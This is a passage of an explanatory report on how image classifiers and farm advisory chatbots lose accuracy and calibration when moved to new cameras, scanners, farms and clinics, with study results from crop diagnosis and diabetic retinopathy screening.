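| Everyday categories (two tasks) | Some varieties of each category | Other varieties |
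| Objects in 345 categories | Photographs | Paintings, sketches, clip art and other drawings |

Some of the remedies change how the model trains. Label smoothing replaces the usual target, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others, with a softer one:

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

With λ = 0.05 and the four grades of breast density, the target is 0.9625 for the right grade and 0.0125 for each of the others, so the model no longer gains by approaching 100%. Entropy regularisation keeps the original targets but rewards the model for spreading its probability:

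$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \alpha\,H\bigl(p(x)\bigr)$$

Here H is entropy, as in the formula for ensembles, and α = 0.1 sets the size of the reward.

The other remedies are post-hoc calibrators, which adjust the outputs of a trained model. Besides temperature scaling, Roschewitz and colleagues tested isotonic regression, which fits a curve from confidence to observed accuracy and requires only that the curve never falls. Energy-based calibration gives each image its own temperature. It learns which energy scores are typical of right answers and which of wrong answers and outliers, then raises the temperature for images that resemble the wrong answers and outliers. Density-aware calibration can be added to any of these methods, and adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from their nearest neighbours in stored data.

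Without post-hoc calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best, and neither technique was as reliable alone. For models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and it halved ECE compared with ordinary training on the two tasks with everyday categories. After post-hoc calibration, however, no training method was consistently better than the others, so a developer who plans to calibrate afterwards can train in the ordinary way.

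For single models, adding unrelated images to the calibration set was the most effective step. Energy-based calibration is designed to use such images. To test whether its good results came from the method or the extra data, the team added the same images, photographs of textures, to the calibration sets of simpler methods. They labelled each texture with equal probability for every answer. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as the energy-based method, and the differences between calibrators given the textures were not statistically significant. Density-aware calibration helped considerably on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tumour slides and had little effect on several other tasks.

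The team chose a number of textures equal to about 10% of the calibration set because this was a good compromise between calibration on familiar data and on shifted data. They judged this partly using shifted data, which a developer would not have before release. The best number also varied between tasks.

Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data, particularly with the textures. A clinic that mostly sees familiar cases could therefore have less accurate confidence scores overall.

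Foundation models, which learn from very large image collections before developers adapt them to a task, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever calibrator the team used. Larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, so size does not explain the advantage. Using textures to adjust the foundation models' confidence scores after training still improved their calibration.

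### Why would photographs of textures help a mammogram model?

A texture photograph contains no information about breast tissue or scanners. In temperature scaling, it can affect only the temperature, T. If the model is confident about a texture whose label gives every class equal probability, the loss is high, and raising T reduces it.

Suppose the leaf classifier gives logits of 4 for blight, 2 for rust and 0 for healthy on each of 100 calibration images, of which 67 show blight, 24 show rust and 9 show healthy leaves. The best temperature is about 2. Adding ten textures with the same logits and uniform labels raises the best temperature to about 2.2 and lowers confidence in blight from 67% to 63% on every image with those logits. The effect is larger if the model is more confident about the textures than about the leaves.

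The formula implies this general reduction in confidence, but it is conjecture that the reduction improved the results on mammograms. Three findings fit that explanation. Calibration on familiar data often got worse, as it would if confidence fell everywhere. The textures helped whether or not they resembled the images in the task. A single temperature for all images also did as well as the energy-based method, which can lower confidence selectively. If the explanation is right, the textures work because models are usually overconfident when conditions change, and they would make calibration worse at a site where the model was already cautious enough. The textures also do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

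Ensembles gave the best calibration overall, especially when their members were foundation models. Roschewitz and colleagues formed them by averaging the probabilities of three models. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better under shift, while calibrating the average worked better on familiar data. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, including on shifted mammograms, eye images and tumour slides.

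This is probably because averaging already lowers confidence when the members disagree. If two models give blight 90% and a third gives it 10%, the average is 63%. If textures have reduced the members' confidence to 70%, 70% and 30%, the average is 57%, which may be too low. The order may matter for a similar reason. Averaging can make an ensemble's confidence too low on familiar data. A temperature fitted to the average would correct this by raising confidence, which would then stay too high when conditions change.

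### Exposure

Several things changed at once in the Imperial College study, as they do in most real moves to a new site. To isolate the camera's effect, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly. They varied the camera's light sensitivity (ISO), shutter speed and aperture, and switched the ceiling lamps on and off. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* describes the resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, which has 202,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models they tested.

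| Model | Original images | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost more than half its accuracy on pictures of the same content taken with the automatic mode most people use. Large pretrained models lost much less. The best camera setting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but Baek and colleagues identified it from the test results, so a camera setting itself automatically may not do as well. Photographing a bright screen in a dark room may also be harder for automatic exposure than photographing a leaf in daylight.

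ImageNet-ES tested whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but did not measure calibration. Plain softmax confidence separated them better than a newer detector called ViM, which classed many misclassified photographs as familiar at the settings where accuracy was close to zero. Softmax confidence had performed near chance in the medical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, where the unfamiliar images showed different content. Low confidence seems to be a useful warning when a photograph of a known object is badly exposed.

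Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, built Lens, a system that photographs a scene at several camera settings and keeps the picture that gives the model's highest confidence score. They also collected ImageNet-ES Diverse, a harder dataset than ImageNet-ES, with 192,000 photographs of objects that do not emit light, under six kinds of lighting. Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on both datasets. Choosing pictures by confidence instead of using automatic exposure raised CLIP's accuracy from 49.0% to 82.5% on ImageNet-ES and from 37.7% to 61.1% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

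But Im and colleagues warn that a badly exposed picture can also produce a confident mistake. Their method chooses pictures whose features resemble those of ordinary photographs and takes a vote among them, which gave 87.9% and 67.3%. The confidence of a picture that Lens selects is the highest of 27 imperfect scores, so it tends to be too high, and an app should recalibrate it before displaying it as a probability.

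Training on simulated image changes is a poor substitute for training on real ones. When Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with heavy digital distortions, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on a standard set of artificially corrupted images, but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES, which contains real photographs. Adding real photographs taken at varied settings to the basic training images raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%.

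### Compression, processing and resolution

Phones also process and compress a picture before any model receives it. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen and used each to photograph the same images of bottles, purses and backpacks. One small classifier then labelled all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of images it was right on at least one phone's photo and wrong on another's.

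They then took raw photographs and changed one step at a time:

| What changed | Accuracy | Images with both a right and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Software that converts the raw data | 50.0% or 54.8% | 14.1% |

Average accuracy barely changed with compression, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the contradictions. On the images with contradictory answers, the classifier was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its confidence was low for most of these images, so a confidence cut-off would have caught many of them. But for a noticeable minority, it was very confident with one phone and unsure with another.

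There is less evidence on resolution alone. Sharma and Tapadiva ran three versions of one blood-cell network at a higher input resolution, which raised F1 by 0.02 to 0.07 on the most difficult collection. This recovered a small part of what the networks had lost, and they did not compare calibration.

### Stains and scanners

Laboratories can isolate a scanner's effect by scanning the same tissue slide on several machines. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast-cancer slides on five scanners. They tested classifiers for tumour grade and three biomarkers, which they had trained on a separate collection using features from 14 networks. AUROC, here the chance that a positive slide scores higher than a negative one, stayed mostly similar across scanners, but the probabilities changed.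 For most pairs of scanners, the classifiers gave systematically higher probabilities to images from one scanner than to images of the same slides from the other. Probabilities from two scanners of the same model agreed almost perfectly.

The patients were the same for every scanner, so the true share with a high-grade tumour was also the same. If the model's average predicted probability differs between two scanners, its probabilities can be well calibrated on at most one of them. A hospital that refers every patient whose predicted probability is above a fixed cut-off would refer different patients depending on which scanner it bought.

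A simple model shows how ranking can survive while calibration fails. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) compared one network's features for identically stained tissue on different scanners. The features formed clouds of similar shape in different positions, as if each scanner had added a roughly constant offset δ. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes the log-odds of a tumour as w·z + b from features z. On the new scanner, it computes

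$$w\cdot(z+\delta)+b = (w\cdot z + b) + w\cdot\delta$$

Every slide's log-odds change by the same amount, so the order of the slides and the AUROC stay the same. If w·δ is 1, a probability of 50% becomes 73% and a probability of 20% becomes 40%. Temperature scaling cannot undo this because it multiplies the log-odds by a constant, whereas the error adds a constant. With more than two labels, the offset can raise one logit more than another and change the predicted label as well. Real networks are more complicated, and *Robustifying pathology foundation models* reports that a full correction requires retraining deep layers.

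Changing the scanner often reduces accuracy too. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested models that detect dividing cells. Their average F1 was 0.683 on images from the scanner they were trained on and 0.325 on images from a different scanner. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) found performance losses in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT, perhaps because scanner settings affect MRI images the most.

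The effect of stain is harder to separate from other differences between laboratories. Sharma and Tapadiva digitally altered the stain colours of blood-cell images and found that one family of networks was almost unaffected, although it did badly on images from another laboratory. Coping with simulated stains is therefore weak evidence that a network will cope with a new laboratory. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses real variation instead. It retrains a network on matching patches of tissue prepared with several stains and imaged on several scanners, so that the same tissue produces similar features each time.

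### Correcting confidence at the new site

If a scanner mainly adds an offset to image features, a clinic could try to remove it without labels by subtracting the average features of its own images. But that average also depends on which cells the images contain. Normal blood contains far more neutrophils than other white cells, so the subtraction also removes part of what makes a neutrophil recognisable. When Sharma and Tapadiva gave the new collections a realistic mix of cells, this correction lowered F1 by 0.07.

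They did better by averaging the features within each predicted cell type and then giving every type equal weight. Average F1 rose in all 18 combinations of collection and cell mix they tested, by 0.059 overall. The ECE fell from 0.348 to 0.290, or to 0.254 when they also applied the original temperature, but both values are still far too high for the confidence scores to be relied on.

A few local labels helped much more. Fitting the temperature on four labelled images from the new collection cut the ECE from 0.351 to 0.165. The ECE was 0.100 with 16 images, 0.088 with 32 and 0.074 with all the labels. An expert could label 32 cells quickly, but a random sample of that size from normal blood would usually contain no basophils, which make up about 1% of white cells. The confidence for basophils would then depend on a temperature fitted entirely to other cells. Fitting a temperature also doesn't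 reduce the number of mistakes the classifier makes at the new site; it only brings the confidence closer to the real accuracy.

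## What happens when crop-diagnosis tools reach new farms and regions?

Much of the hope for diagnosing crops by phone began with PlantVillage, a set of laboratory photographs that Nalwanga and colleagues also used to train their classifier. In 2016, researchers showed that a neural network could identify 26 diseases in 14 crops from these photographs with over 99% accuracy. In *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs*, Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé (2026) describe this accuracy as an upper limit that tools had no realistic chance of reaching in real use. When another team applied the same approach to field photographs of cassava in Tanzania, accuracy dropped substantially.

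Newer networks still do much worse on photographs from outside their training dataset. Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026), in *AgriSense*, trained several on PlantVillage and tested them on 238 photographs from PlantSeg, a collection of diseased plants in natural settings. All 238 showed diseases for which the networks had a label. The best network scored 99.3% on PlantVillage images not used in training and 27.2% on the PlantSeg photographs. Because the PlantSeg sample was small, the second figure is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way, but this is far less than the drop.

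Home scores may be this high because test sets contain near-copies of training images. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) found 3,233 duplicate links between the training, validation and test sets of the plant photographs they gathered. But after they removed the duplicates and divided the images again, their classifier still scored 98.5%.

Crop-diagnosis models may lose accuracy on new farms because photographs from one source share features unrelated to disease. Ahmed and Abbas trained a simple classifier on only the borders and framing of their images, and it picked the right one of 120 labels 23.7% of the time, against 0.8% for guessing. A diagnosis model can use the same cues. They occur equally in training and test images, so using them raises the model's score on an ordinary test, but they may be absent or misleading on a new farm.

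### A new orchard, a new collection, a new continent

Training on field photographs does not remove the problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) cut 1,366 peach leaves out of public images, many of them smartphone pictures taken in varied light. They labelled each leaf as healthy or with one of five kinds of damage, trained 14 networks, and tested them on leaves from a commercial orchard in Spain's Murcia region.

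Twelve of the 14 networks did worse in the orchard, and the average loss was 0.211 macro F1. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each class, so rare kinds of damage count as much as healthy leaves. The table gives macro F1 for five of them. "Attention" means an added module that gives more weight to informative parts of the image.

| Network | Public leaves | Orchard | Orchard, after retraining there |
|---|---|---|---|
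| EfficientNetB5 with attention | 0.849 | 0.548 | 0.823 |
| EfficientNetB3 with attention | 0.819 | 0.562 | 0.930 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.817 | 0.657 | 0.610 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.853 |
| VGG16 | 0.750 | 0.326 | 0.621 |

The network that scored highest on public leaf images lost over a third of its score in the orchard. EfficientNetB3 ranked fifth on the public images but did best in the orchard, so a grower choosing by published scores would have passed over the network that worked best there.

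The networks did worse in the orchard, but how much worse is less certain. The orchard test had only about 37 leaves, and probably one or two of them showed insect damage. If there was only one, classifying it correctly or incorrectly would change macro F1 by about 0.25, more than the average loss. The public scores also cover six classes, while the orchard scores cover four, because bacterial spot and mites did not occur there. Accuracy depends less on a single leaf, and it fell for all 14 networks, from an average of 91% to 69%.

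Retraining on the remaining orchard leaves, fewer than 150, improved 11 of the 14 networks, which is encouraging for anyone who can label a small local sample. However, Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues tried three ways of retraining and reported the best for each network, judged on the same 37 leaves, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

Models can also fail on new data from the same country. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, used three collections of rice-leaf photographs from Bangladesh, one taken in a studio and two in fields. He trained on one collection and tested on another in all six possible directions, using three networks with three random starts each, for a total of 54 models. Average macro F1 was 0.719 within a collection and 0.436 across collections.

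Part of that gap may come from weak starting models, since those trained on the two field collections scored only 0.62 and 0.64 even on test images from their own collection. But Paul limited each transfer test to the diseases that both collections contained, which left two classes in four tests and three in the other two. If the classes were equally common, random guessing would average about 0.44, so the transferred models did about as well on average as guessing.

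Paul also tested several explanations and repairs:

- **Varied training images.** Rotating, flipping and recolouring the training images raised macro F1 by 0.070 on average and helped in 15 of 18 cases.
- **Removing the background.** Blacking out everything except the leaf raised it by 0.066, but the benefit varied so much between directions that it could be chance (p = 0.062).
- **A large pretrained network.** DINOv2 scored 0.721 within collections and 0.451 across them, almost the same as the smaller networks.
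- **Adjusting to the new images.** Adaptive batch normalisation recomputes a network's internal averages from unlabelled images at the new site. It made ResNet50 worse in all six directions, by 0.119 on average.

The last method tended to do more harm where the mix of diseases differed more between collections. Sharma and Tapadiva had the same problem when they subtracted average features from their blood-cell images.

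Satellite crop maps can fail for a different reason. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested a released model that assigns each patch of land to one of 13 classes, such as maize, soybeans or forest, using three satellite images from different dates. Its developers had trained it for this task on about 5,000 samples from the United States. Kolluru and colleagues ran it unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries. Average accuracy was 0.65 in the United States and 0.40 in Europe.

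Much of the decline in accuracy came from the dates of the images rather than from distance. Kolluru and colleagues kept the location fixed and changed only the dates, and accuracy fell sharply when the images missed the local growing season. A wheat field after harvest, for example, can look like unplanted land. Anyone using the model abroad can reduce this problem without retraining it by choosing image dates from a local crop calendar.

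Merging the classes that the model most often confused, which reduced the total from 13 to 10, also helped. Accuracy rose at every site, by 8.4 percentage points on average. It could not have fallen, because merging can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, but macro F1 rose too, by 0.070. A tool that cannot tell two crops apart in a new region could at least report the group they belong to.

### Does confidence give a warning?

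The peach and rice studies use accuracy and F1 to measure how often models fail on new leaves. They do not report calibration or abstention, so readers cannot tell whether a farmer would have had any warning. This omission is serious because a tool that is wrong half the time is much less dangerous if its confidence is low when it is wrong.

CropCop, a classifier small enough for a phone, reports confidence results only for familiar data. It has 120 labels across 35 crops and other plants. On 16,363 test images, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.58%. It made 252 mistakes, 82 of them with confidence above 95%, including 18 above 99%.

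Those 82 mistakes do not mean that CropCop is badly calibrated. Judging from its coverage figures, it gave over 95% confidence to between 15,500 and 16,000 images, so about one in 190 of those answers was wrong. But these mistakes are hard to remove by abstaining. Ahmed and Abbas set confidence cut-offs on validation images and applied them to the test images:

| Coverage | Accuracy on accepted images | Approximate number of mistakes accepted |
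|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.46% | 252 |
| 97.9% | 99.41% | 95 |
| 94.8% | 99.67% | 51 |
| 79.7% | 99.68% | 42 |

Abstaining on the least confident 5% of images removes about 200 of the 252 mistakes. Abstaining on another 15% (about 2,500 images) removes only about nine more. The remaining mistakes have confidence scores as high as those of most correct answers, so a stricter cut-off mainly discards correct diagnoses.

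These results do not show how the cut-offs would work on a new farm. CropCop always picks one of its 120 labels, and Ahmed and Abbas did not test it on unsupported crops, new diseases, images without plants or photographs from an independent source. They advise against presenting it as an autonomous diagnostic tool.

Saad Saoud and colleagues ran some of these tests on their PlantVillage networks. They set each network's confidence cut-off so that about 95% of PlantVillage validation images passed, then applied it to two sets of outside photographs. One set had 671 images of crops that are not in PlantVillage, and the other had 131 images of diseased blueberry, raspberry and soybean plants, which PlantVillage includes only as healthy plants. None of the networks' 38 labels was correct for any image in either set. These images are closer to what a farmer might photograph than the cars and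 flowers in Shah's apple-leaf test.

The table also gives accuracy and ECE for the 238 outside photographs with known diseases. Saad Saoud and colleagues built the "final layer" networks by keeping a pretrained network fixed and training only a simple classifier on its features. They trained every layer of the "whole network" versions.

| Network | Training | Outside accuracy | Outside ECE | Unseen crops accepted | Unseen diseases accepted |
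|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Final layer | 20.2% | 0.567 | 61% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Final layer | 24.6% | 0.416 | 38% | 38% |
| ViT-B/16 | Final layer | 21.7% | 0.500 | 25% | 18% |
| CLIP | Final layer | 24.9% | 0.532 | 48% | 38% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole network | 25.1% | 0.414 | 6% | 8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Whole network | 25.8% | 0.355 | 7% | 8% |
| ViT-B/16 | Whole network | 27.2% | 0.280 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
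| CLIP | None | 30.3% | 0.091 | 99% | 98% |

The fully trained networks detected unseen crops much more reliably, accepting 7% or fewer of them, compared with between a quarter and three-fifths for the classifiers that had only their final layer trained. The two groups also differed in training time and image augmentation, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training every layer.

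CLIP without any crop training had the best accuracy and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on outside photographs, but its confidence cut-off let through nearly all the unseen crops. It was only 12.6% accurate on PlantVillage, and its confidence on those images was no higher than on plants it had no label for. Low ECE at a new site therefore doesn't guarantee that a confidence cut-off will catch unfamiliar plants.

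The near-perfect detection by ViT-B/16 also calls for some caution, because the familiar images came from a laboratory and the unfamiliar ones from the web. The network may have separated them by photographic style rather than by differences in the plants. Its results on the 238 known diseases support this explanation. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the network's average confidence on those photographs was at most 27% + 28%, or 55%. A cut-off that accepts 95% of laboratory images would probably reject many of them, even though the right label was available.

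Such warnings would still be useful, since 73% of the answers were wrong. But an app that rejected most photographs from a new region could diagnose little there, even though it had detected the shift. A fairer test of whether it can recognise an unfamiliar disease would compare known and unknown diseases photographed on the same farms with the same phones.

AgriSense is mainly about a robot in a simulated greenhouse, and these checks are also separate from that system. The robot's model proposes where it should go and whether it should spray, and no confidence or unfamiliarity score can stop a proposal. A basic input check blocked all 52 test cases with missing, outdated or unsynchronised readings, but accepted all 64 with extreme or non-finite numbers. A separate guard rejects commands outside the permitted range, but it can still allow the wrong treatment if the command is within that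 range.

The satellite study by Kolluru and colleagues tested a model's ordinary confidence scores under a real change of conditions, using images from the wrong part of the season. Confidence stayed high while accuracy collapsed. Expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose in seven of eight paired comparisons. In each affected scene, the model gave confident but almost entirely wrong labels to between 12% and 51% of the area.

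Monte Carlo dropout gave a better signal. It runs the same model several times, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and averages the predictions. As in an ensemble, disagreement between the runs raises the entropy of the average. Entropy increased in all eight comparisons, which makes it a promising warning that something is wrong with a whole scene, though a rise does not by itself identify which fields the model has mislabelled. The repeated runs are also easier for a satellite mapping service to handle than for an app on a cheap phone.

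### Damage claims from Kenyan maize farms

Some tools have a rule for difficult cases, including one that Hagbe and colleagues built for crop insurance in Kenya. Insured farmers photograph their maize during the season and receive a payout if it is damaged. Missed damage can leave a farmer without money they are owed, while a false alarm leads to an extra review. Hagbe and colleagues used 23,804 photographs taken by farmers in eight counties.

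Their system has two stages. A small model estimates the probability that the crop in a photograph is damaged. If the probability is above a cut-off, the photograph goes to a second model, which identifies the kind of damage. Otherwise the system records the crop as healthy. The developers wanted the first stage to catch at least 95% of damaged crops. At a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 97.4% and reduced the second model's workload by 13.2%. At 0.6, the workload fell by 22.6%, but the first stage caught only 92.9%.

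The second model, which Hagbe and colleagues call the "expert", is another neural network, so the system does not defer to a person. The cut-off depends on the predicted probability of damage, not on whether the photograph is familiar. The team had removed photographs of flooding, disease, pests, wind, animal damage and nutrient deficiency, mostly because there were too few or they were hard to tell apart. "Damaged" therefore means drought or weeds. If a flooded field looks unlike either, the first model may give it a low probability of damage, and the farmer's claim would not reach the second model.

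Hagbe and colleagues also tested blur, sensor noise and colour changes. The first model sent more photographs to the second stage, which is the safer response. The second model's accuracy stayed stable, while a single model doing the whole task lost 17–26% of its performance. Hagbe and colleagues acknowledge that the second model stayed stable because it received clean copies of the degraded photographs, not because it was robust. A farmer with a scratched lens has no clean copy to send, so both models would receive the same poor image. The test supports escalating doubtful photographs, but does not show that the second diagnosis would be right.

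### Advice by chatbot

Unlike a photo app, which has a fixed list of answers, a chatbot can also ask a question or decline to advise. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five pilot services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. These formed the AIEP Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran. Farmers could reach the services through channels such as WhatsApp, phone apps and ordinary phone calls.

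In a typical call, a speech-recognition model transcribes the farmer's question and a translation model puts it into English. A language model then looks up farming documents and, if needed, a weather forecast, and writes a reply. Two more steps translate the reply and read it aloud. In an example from Collis and colleagues, a bean farmer in Kenya asks when to plant and hears an answer within 5 to 8 seconds. None of the steps they describe checks how sure the system is before it replies.

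An early mistake in this chain can be impossible to notice later. In one case, the speech model transcribed the Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" as a similar word that the next model translated as "mosquitoes". In another, translation models translated a spelling of "paddy" as "money". The language model then received a clear English question on the wrong subject. Its confidence might have been high, and justified for the question it received. A warning would have to come from the speech or translation model, or from repeating the question to the farmer before answering.

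Collis and colleagues say that language models still need to get better at asking farmers for missing information. They also warn that a system that looks up trusted documents can still retrieve the wrong passage or add unsupported advice.

The main evaluation, a survey of over 800 farmers, found a net promoter score of about 60 (the percentage who would strongly recommend the service minus the percentage who would not). The average for digital farming services was 46 worldwide and 26 in Kenya. About a third of farmers said the information was not easy to understand, even though 30% of those surveyed had a university or other higher qualification, well above the norm for smallholders. The survey measured satisfaction, and farmers may be satisfied with confident advice that turns out to be wrong.

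*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) presents a test of whether a chatbot withholds an answer when it should. The test covers farming questions in standard Bengali and five regional dialects, and draws on 284 official publications from Bangladesh. Of its 85,979 items, 3,216 are requests that a chatbot should refuse because they are unsafe or outside its scope. Another 16,896 leave out something important, such as the crop, which the chatbot should ask for.

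For the incomplete questions, the right response is to ask for whichever of six details would help most. Reza and colleagues rank the details by the expected value of perfect information, a measure of how much an answer would improve the decision. If the goal is to give the right advice d, and a is a possible answer to question q, then

$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\max_d P(d \text{ is right} \mid a) \;-\; \max_d P(d \text{ is right})$$

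Suppose a farmer reports yellow leaves, and there is a 60% chance that the cause is a lack of nitrogen and a 40% chance that it is a virus. Recommending fertiliser immediately would be right 60% of the time. If asking which leaves turned yellow first would settle the cause, that question would raise the chance of giving the right advice by 40 percentage points, to 100%. Asking about the size of the farm would not raise it at all, because the answer would not change the advice.

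Reza and colleagues tested five existing models and one they had fine-tuned on KrishokChat. Fine-tuning greatly improved answers to general farming questions but made the model less likely to refuse safety-critical ones. They call this analysis exploratory, but it is a good reason to test refusals again after adapting a chatbot to local farming.

Even when Reza and colleagues gave the models the correct source passage for questions about treatment, 4% to 7% of replies contained chemical advice that the source did not support, so caution was still needed. The models also did much worse on real farmers' questions, which were short, colloquial and often incomplete. Asking the farmer for more detail would be most useful for these questions.

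## What happens when clinical models reach new hospitals and patients?

Clinics can usually refer a doubtful case to a specialist, which few farmers using a crop app can do. Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, relied on such referrals when it reached clinics in Thailand. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could, in principle, answer within ten minutes, and it was over 90% accurate in the laboratory.

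### Rejected photographs in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using a system that refused to grade photographs below a set quality. They found that this cut-off was poorly suited to the pictures ordinary clinics produce. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

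Earlier tests could not have revealed the problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme, all of them gradable, so it measured the model's accuracy on images it could grade but not what share of images it could grade. Studies of AI eye screening commonly leave ungradable images out of their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review that found about 31 that did so.

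Patients whose photographs were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses believed some of the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes, and they lost time trying to retake or edit them. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because an immediate referral could cause hardship. Slow internet connections added to the delays, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

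The research team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' medical records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The model abstained as often as before, but each abstention now took some of a specialist's time and usually spared the patient a day's travel.

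*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai trial, which ended in March 2020 and screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The model remained accurate in these ordinary clinics, detecting 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, against 84.8% for the regional specialists who read the same images. It raised about as many false alarms as they did. Rejected images remained a problem, and Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts their share at 8% to 39%. The programme referred 31.5% of all patients, for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

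Referral helps only if the patient reaches a doctor. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, warn that specialist care may not be available even if screening works, and that the trial suggested better attendance but did not prove it. According to the registration of a follow-up project, Veeva's *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, very few of the referred patients went to see a doctor. By contrast, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to follow up a referral after AI-assisted screening. Most of those programmes also took other steps to encourage attendance, so the gain cannot be credited to the model alone.

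The same Google system has now screened more than 600,000 people in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on a random sample of 4,537 images. Among the gradable images, the model classified 97.0% of severe cases as severe and the rest as moderate, which still led to a referral. But it rejected 947 images (20.9%), while human graders rejected only 596 (13.1%), so people could read at least 351 of the images it rejected. The rejection rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for everyone else, possibly because cataracts and small pupils make older patients' images less clear.

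At these rates, 1,000 patients would produce about 209 rejections. If severe disease is as common among the rejected patients as among the others (3.7%), about eight of them have it. To avoid missing those eight, the clinic would send roughly 200 people without severe disease for further examination. Brant and colleagues set the quality cut-off to favour accurate diagnosis, but note that each institution could move it.

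An easier remedy is to report a bad photograph while the patient is still in the chair. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* tested this with 1,294 people over 65. The system classified 28.7% of the first photographs as poor and identified the fault, and staff retook each one once. 71.6% of the retakes were good enough, which left about 8% of images unusable. Replacing the bad photographs also raised the detection of mild disease from 78.5% to 87.6%.

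Google's results do not apply to other products. Retinal Physician describes an English comparison of eight approved systems on the same screening programme, in which the systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy patients. Each system was fairly consistent across ethnic groups, usually within two percentage points. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found that sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% between systems in Indian public clinics.

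### When referring doubtful cases stops helping

A model can misdiagnose a photograph that is sharp enough to pass a quality check, so some systems can also abstain when the diagnosis is uncertain. Ophthalmology 360's *AI-OCT reduces false-positive referrals for diabetic macular edema* describes an AI that labelled 7.2% of cross-sectional eye scans "ungradable" and another 4.4% "uncertain". The usual method is to rank cases by the model's confidence and send those with the lowest confidence to an expert.

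This works only if the model makes more of its mistakes when it is unsure. Suppose a model reads 100 scans at its home hospital and 100 at a new one:

| Confidence | Scans | Mistakes at home | Mistakes at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 9 | 9 |
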